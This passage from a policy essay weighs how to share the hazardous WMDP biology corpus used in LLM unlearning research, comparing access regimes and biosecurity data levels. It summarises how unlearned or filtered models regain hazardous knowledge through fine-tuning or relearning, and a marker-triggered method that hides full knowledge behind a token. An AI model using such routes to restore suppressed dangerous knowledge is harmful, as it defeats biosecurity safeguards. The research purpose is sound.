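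Case-by-case approval adds a judgement about the project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses committees to decide who may see human genetic data. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, these committees can take months, researchers complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Such a delay would be a serious problem in unlearning research, where a student project may last only one term. The delay would be easier to justify if reviewers could reliably tell dangerous applicants from honest ones, but a proposal to test whether a safeguard survives fine-tuning looks almost the same as a proposal to break it.

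### Bringing the program to the text

In a trusted research environment, the data stays on a secure computer system. Approved researchers submit programs to run there, and only checked results leave the system. OpenSAFELY does this for patient records in England, so researchers can analyse the records without receiving a copy.

Unlike the other methods, this would stop recipients from passing the corpus on. But it suits medical statistics better than unlearning. A medical researcher typically wants to take out a table of averages, which a person can inspect, whereas an unlearning researcher wants to take out a model, and nobody can read its billions of weights to see what text they contain. Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid exporting the weights of models trained on highly hazardous data.

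If the operator applied that rule to every model trained on the biology corpus, researchers couldn't publish their unlearned models, and others couldn't test the unlearning by attacking those models. The rule makes more sense for a filtered model that someone has fine-tuned on the corpus, because that model now contains what the filter kept out. An unlearned model should contain no more hazardous knowledge than the original, so the operator could allow the export of unlearned models whose originals are already public.

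Computing power is another difficulty. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the existing examples don't involve large-scale AI training, and they want the US Congress to pay for a shared system because small laboratories couldn't afford their own. Many unlearning experiments are small enough to run in such a system. Filtering is harder to accommodate. EleutherAI needed 80 high-end AI chips for about a day and a half to filter its training data. Letting researchers build the filter inside the system and take it out would be easier, but a filter derived from the corpus discloses something about its contents.

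### Releasing a list or a sample

Publishing only the papers' identifiers would make attackers assemble the text themselves, but researchers would have to do the same. Research groups would have different subscriptions and text-extraction software, so two groups with the same list would train on different text. If their results disagreed, they wouldn't know whether the method or the text was responsible.

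A small sample would avoid that problem. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, tested how much of a forget corpus unlearning needs. A coreset is a small part of a dataset that works about as well as the whole. They drew random samples from the WMDP corpora, ran unlearning on each sample with RMU and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), and compared the results with unlearning on the full corpora. The table gives WMDP accuracy for Zephyr-7B in per cent. Chance is 25, and lower accuracy means more thorough unlearning.

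| Subject and method | Before unlearning | Full forget set | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.7 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Biology, NPO | 64.7 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 44.5 | 26.4 | 26.7 |
| Cybersecurity, NPO | 44.5 | 31.8 | 32.8 |

The samples worked as well as the full set, and MMLU scores were at most about one point lower than with the full set. However, a small sample needs many more training passes. With RMU, even 1% was enough, but only after more than 70 passes instead of the usual one. Choosing the sample by any of three more sophisticated methods worked no better than choosing it at random, once the researchers allowed for random variation.

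Pal and colleagues also had an OpenAI model pick out the words most relevant to biosecurity from each sample. Unlearning from those words alone achieved most of the effect. This fits the evidence from machine-written corpora that unlearning mainly needs text that activates what a model already knows. Pal and colleagues suspect that the documents overlap so much that most are redundant, and that the benchmark may be easier than real unlearning.

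The WMDP team's RMU procedure reportedly used only the first 600 biology papers, about 2.5% of the corpus. Giving researchers just those papers would have been enough for them to repeat the team's main experiment. The 5% sample is about 1,200 papers if the full set means the whole corpus, but only 30 if it means the 600.

Releasing only a sample of the papers would not protect an unlearned model, since five abstracts can restore most of the biology score. It might help a good deal with a filtered model. At 10,000 tokens per paper, 1,200 papers contain 12 million tokens and 30 contain 300,000, whereas EleutherAI fine-tuned its filtered models on about 300 million. However, the medical experiments suggest that a filtered model can catch up at predicting text after about 100,000 tokens, so by that measure even 30 papers would be too many.

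Unlearning from a sample may also produce weaker safeguards. In the jailbreak tests, models unlearned from samples resisted about as well as those unlearned from the full corpus. But when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned models on school mathematics or news stories, some of those unlearned from samples regained the biology knowledge faster and more fully. The fine-tuning result is especially relevant to developers who plan to release a model's weights.

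Some projects need more than a small sample. A 2026 project at the Korean company NAVER used 5,000 of the biology documents, and EleutherAI used the whole corpus to build its filter. A sensible arrangement would be to publish a small standard sample for comparing unlearning methods and share the rest only with people who can explain why they need it.

### Whether results from harmless text carry over

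Researchers can avoid hazardous text by working with a harmless subject. Glarou and Jaggi chose medicine for their pretraining experiments because small models learn enough of it to measure and because it is closely related to biology, which the model should keep. This makes it possible to check whether suppressing medical knowledge also suppresses knowledge of biology. Anyone can get the text, and the researchers published their code.

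The coreset experiments provide some evidence that findings carry over from harmless corpora to hazardous ones. Pal and colleagues found the same effect when they unlearned Harry Potter books and news articles, so someone who had studied only the novels would have reached the right conclusion about biology. Similarly, a researcher could have used the WMDP team's economics, law and physics corpora to discover both the strength of RMU and its damage to neighbouring subjects, without any text about pathogens.

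Quantitative results from stand-in subjects carry over less well. The amount of text a filtered model needs to recover differs a thousandfold between the medical experiments and EleutherAI's, and the choice of subject may partly explain this. Medicine is so common on the web that Glarou and Jaggi had to remove more than twice as large a share of their training text as EleutherAI did. The remaining text may therefore prepare a model differently for fine-tuning on each subject, and experiments on stand-ins alone can't show how large that difference is.

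A method may need changes even when it is moved from one hazardous subject to another. *Mark, Don't Erase*, the NAVER project (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026), developed a way to make refusals more selective in biology and then applied it to cybersecurity. There, the researchers had to add ordinary security text to the material the model should keep. Harmless security knowledge lies so close to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise have refused too much, which they would not have learned from an economics corpus.

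The WMDP stand-ins consist of textbook paragraphs, so they can't show how a method performs on long research papers. They are also a poor test of how a model behaves when its training data never covered a subject, because models learn economics and law from many other sources.

Somebody with access to the biology corpus could test how well harmless text stands in for it by running ten unlearning methods on biology, law and medicine, using the same model and the same tests. If the methods ranked in much the same order on all three, most researchers could develop new ones on harmless text and leave the final check on biology to a few groups. If the order changed, researchers would have a strong argument for wider access to the biology corpus.

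The table below compares the options for the biology corpus. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured any of these restrictions on a forget corpus.

| Option | What it would mainly prevent | Main cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | nothing | none |
| Click-through terms | anonymous and casual downloads | a few minutes |
| Identity checks | access under a false name | some independent researchers lose access |
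| Case-by-case approval | access without a credible project | weeks or months of waiting |
| Secure computing environment | copying of the text | expense, and difficulty publishing models |
| Identifiers without text | immediate use for training | groups end up with different text |
| Small sample | attacks that need a lot of text | too little for building filters |
| Harmless stand-in | any use of the hazardous text | uncertain relevance to hazardous subjects |

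### New text made from restricted text

Most of these restrictions apply to a file, but researchers use that file to make other resources. EleutherAI turned the biology corpus into a keyword list, rewritten papers and test questions. *Mark, Don't Erase* is a particularly clear example because its method works by teaching the model hazardous answers.

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it knows what it is refusing. They took 5,000 documents from the corpus and gave every sentence a hazard score. A small language model first turns a sentence $s$ into a vector $e(s)$ that represents its meaning. The researchers averaged the vectors of sentences with laboratory vocabulary to get $\mu_{\text{lab}}$, and those of sentences with clinical vocabulary to get $\mu_{\text{clin}}$. The score is

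$$h(s) = \frac{e(s)\cdot a}{\|e(s)\|\,\|a\|}, \qquad a = \mu_{\text{lab}} - \mu_{\text{clin}}$$

The score approaches 1 when a sentence points in the laboratory direction and is negative when it points in the clinical direction. Lee and colleagues put a special marker in front of the higher-scoring sentences, about 40% of the total, and trained the model on the result. They then trained it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, which a language model had written from the corpus, to answer when the marker was present and refuse when it wasn't.

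On Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, this lowered the WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9% in ordinary use, which is below chance because refusals count as wrong. General knowledge declined much less than it did with ordinary refusal training. But when the operator supplied the marker, the model scored 80.4%, so it had kept all of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues designed the method for closed models and say that it doesn't protect against someone who has the weights.

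Their work produced at least four things from the restricted text: a marked copy, a set of scores, questions with answers, and trained models. Each raises a different problem. The marked copy is still the corpus. The scores contain no biology, but they could help someone sort an unranked corpus. They would do so crudely, because they depend on vocabulary rather than usefulness to an attacker. In the one document that Lee and colleagues reprint in full, the marked sentences are ordinary immunology.

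The questions and answers could matter more than the papers. For one experiment, another language model expanded the answers to a median of 84 words, or roughly 168,000 words in total. Yang and colleagues found that rewritten text can teach a model facts that it fails to learn from the original documents. If that holds here, which nobody seems to have tested, restricting the papers but not the answers would protect only the version that is harder to learn from.

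It is unclear whether the WMDP terms cover questions that a language model wrote from the corpus. People who applied through SecureBio's form promised not to share the corpus with anyone but their listed collaborators. One could reasonably argue that the questions are a new dataset or that they are the corpus in another form. It is also unclear whether Lee and colleagues got their copy through the form or after the project had moved the file to Hugging Face.

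Their paper gives a project page but doesn't state whether the questions, the marked text or the trained models are available. It does include the vocabulary lists, some sample output and the one reprinted document. Its ethics statement notes that the WMDP team screened the benchmark for sensitive information before release. This is true of the test questions but doesn't apply to the papers that the team made available only through a form.

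Better terms would name these products. They could require permission to share any text that quotes or paraphrases the papers, any questions with answers, and any model fine-tuned to learn the material. They could let researchers freely publish test scores and unlearned copies of public models. Keyword lists are a harder case. They contain almost no biology, and developers need them to build filters, but a newcomer can also use a good list to learn what to search for.

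EleutherAI was fairly open, publishing its code and a set of models trained with different combinations of filtering and later safeguards so that other researchers could study how removing part of the training data changes a model. It saw little danger in this because it regards the biology in WMDP as only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The models are valuable to defenders because few academic groups could afford such pretraining runs.

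### What outsiders found because they had access

RMU's history shows why outside testing matters. Without the relearning results of Łucki and colleagues, a developer might have trusted the WMDP team's more encouraging tests, concluded that a model was safe, and released it.

That episode is a good argument for access, though less clearly for access to the biology corpus. Łucki and colleagues needed the unlearned model and the test questions, which the WMDP team had published, but they could have used the open retain corpus instead of the restricted abstracts. If the WMDP team had refused every request for the biology corpus, outsiders would very likely have discovered the weakness anyway. If it had withheld the unlearned model, outsiders would have had to make their own, which would have required a forget corpus.

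The restriction hinders researchers more when they want to develop better unlearning methods. They have to train on hazardous biology to show that a new method removes it, and a second group has to train on the same text to check the claim. If only a few groups have the text, fewer people can catch a mistake. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing biological models, similarly describes how hard it is for outsiders to evaluate what a model might be able to do when it has learned from inaccessible datasets.

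If the form had deterred many researchers, a good number of papers would probably test unlearning only on cybersecurity, whose corpus anyone could download. The work discussed here shows no clear sign of this. Pal et al., Łucki et al., Dang et al. and Lee et al. all worked with both subjects. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine, but they attribute the choice to what small models can learn and don't mention access. Even a paper that tests only cybersecurity would be weak evidence that the form deterred anyone, because the WMDP team had both corpora and still used only cybersecurity in its own relearning test.

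These papers are a poor sample for this purpose, because a group that gave up after seeing the form would have published nothing. It would be better to collect every paper that used a WMDP corpus for unlearning and check whether the share using only the cybersecurity corpus fell after the project replaced the form with a Hugging Face link. A clear fall would suggest that the form had steered researchers away from biology. No change would suggest that a short form with a 24-hour reply hinders research very little.

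### The proposal for biosecurity data levels

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues called for controls on a small part of biological data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* describes the system in more detail. The system has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), named after the safety levels of biological laboratories.

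| Level | Data it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | everything not listed below | open |
| BDL-1 | sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | managed, with logs |
| BDL-2 | data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | accredited users |
| BDL-3 | data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | approved uses, in a secure environment |
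| BDL-4 | data on variants with enhanced traits, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | prior screening, in a secure environment |

Axios reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The two papers claim only that the researchers had endorsed the general idea of controlling data to prevent the harmful use of AI. Pannu, who helped write both papers, guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay open and that the strictest levels would affect at most a few dozen laboratories.

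A corpus of published papers would almost certainly fall outside the system. The proposed rules cover newly created data, and the WMDP papers already exist. The examples are sequences, structures and laboratory measurements, and every other type of data belongs to BDL-0. The definitions are open to interpretation, because they refer to what an AI system could learn from the data, and a new paper might include a table of measurements that belongs in a higher level. But Pannu told Axios that the proposal is about models trained on biological data, not off-the-shelf versions of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

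The reasoning behind the proposal also counts against restricting the biology corpus. Pannu describes laboratory data as a useful point of control because producing it is expensive and takes expertise. If its producer doesn't publish it, an attacker can't easily get it elsewhere. The WMDP team's expert selection of papers was also expensive, but an attacker can find the papers themselves by searching.

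Bloomfield and colleagues make one argument that applies to text. If nobody can get the data needed to fine-tune a filtered model, developers can release the model's weights with less worry. A forget corpus is this kind of data in a different form. But the argument depends on also restricting access to substitutes, and access to journal articles is much less restricted than access to unpublished measurements.

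BioTIER comes closer to covering text. It recommends that developers remove one category of hazardous content from pretraining data and have models refuse all requests for it, with an exception for researchers who are checking that the filtering works. That exception almost exactly describes the researchers who need a forget corpus. Verified scientists could access a second category under their institutions' supervision. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes managed access for biological data more broadly, partly to get data out of the separate collections where researchers struggle to use it. On that view, a well-run managed access system could give some researchers more access than they have now.

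Bloomfield and colleagues also say fair oversight requires objective rules, a neutral decision-maker, a guaranteed timetable with a right of appeal, and the same obligations for everyone. SecureBio's form was quick and applied to anyone who asked, but it listed no criteria for approval and no way to appeal, and SecureBio researchers had helped write the WMDP paper. These faults matter little when a form is easy to pass, but they would matter a great deal if it were made strict.

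The published criticism of the data levels is mostly sympathetic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it entered human cells. The proposal would probably have put much of that work in BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to decide before anyone knew how serious this one would be, and even a short delay could have slowed the vaccines.

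Withholding data could also make models less useful. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) observes that the most competitive AI systems learn from vast amounts of general data, and that leaving out sensitive material can mean leaving out much of that data. The experiments with filtered protein models are reassuring, since removing viral proteins hardly affected predictions about other proteins, but this doesn't help researchers who work on viruses.

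Bloomfield and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about their own levels, which are based on the assumption that a model needs data about a dangerous trait to learn about it. Some models already need only a virus's sequence, not laboratory measurements, to predict how well it will survive and spread. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if models became good enough at working out what the restricted data would have shown, because the levels would then restrict the wrong data.
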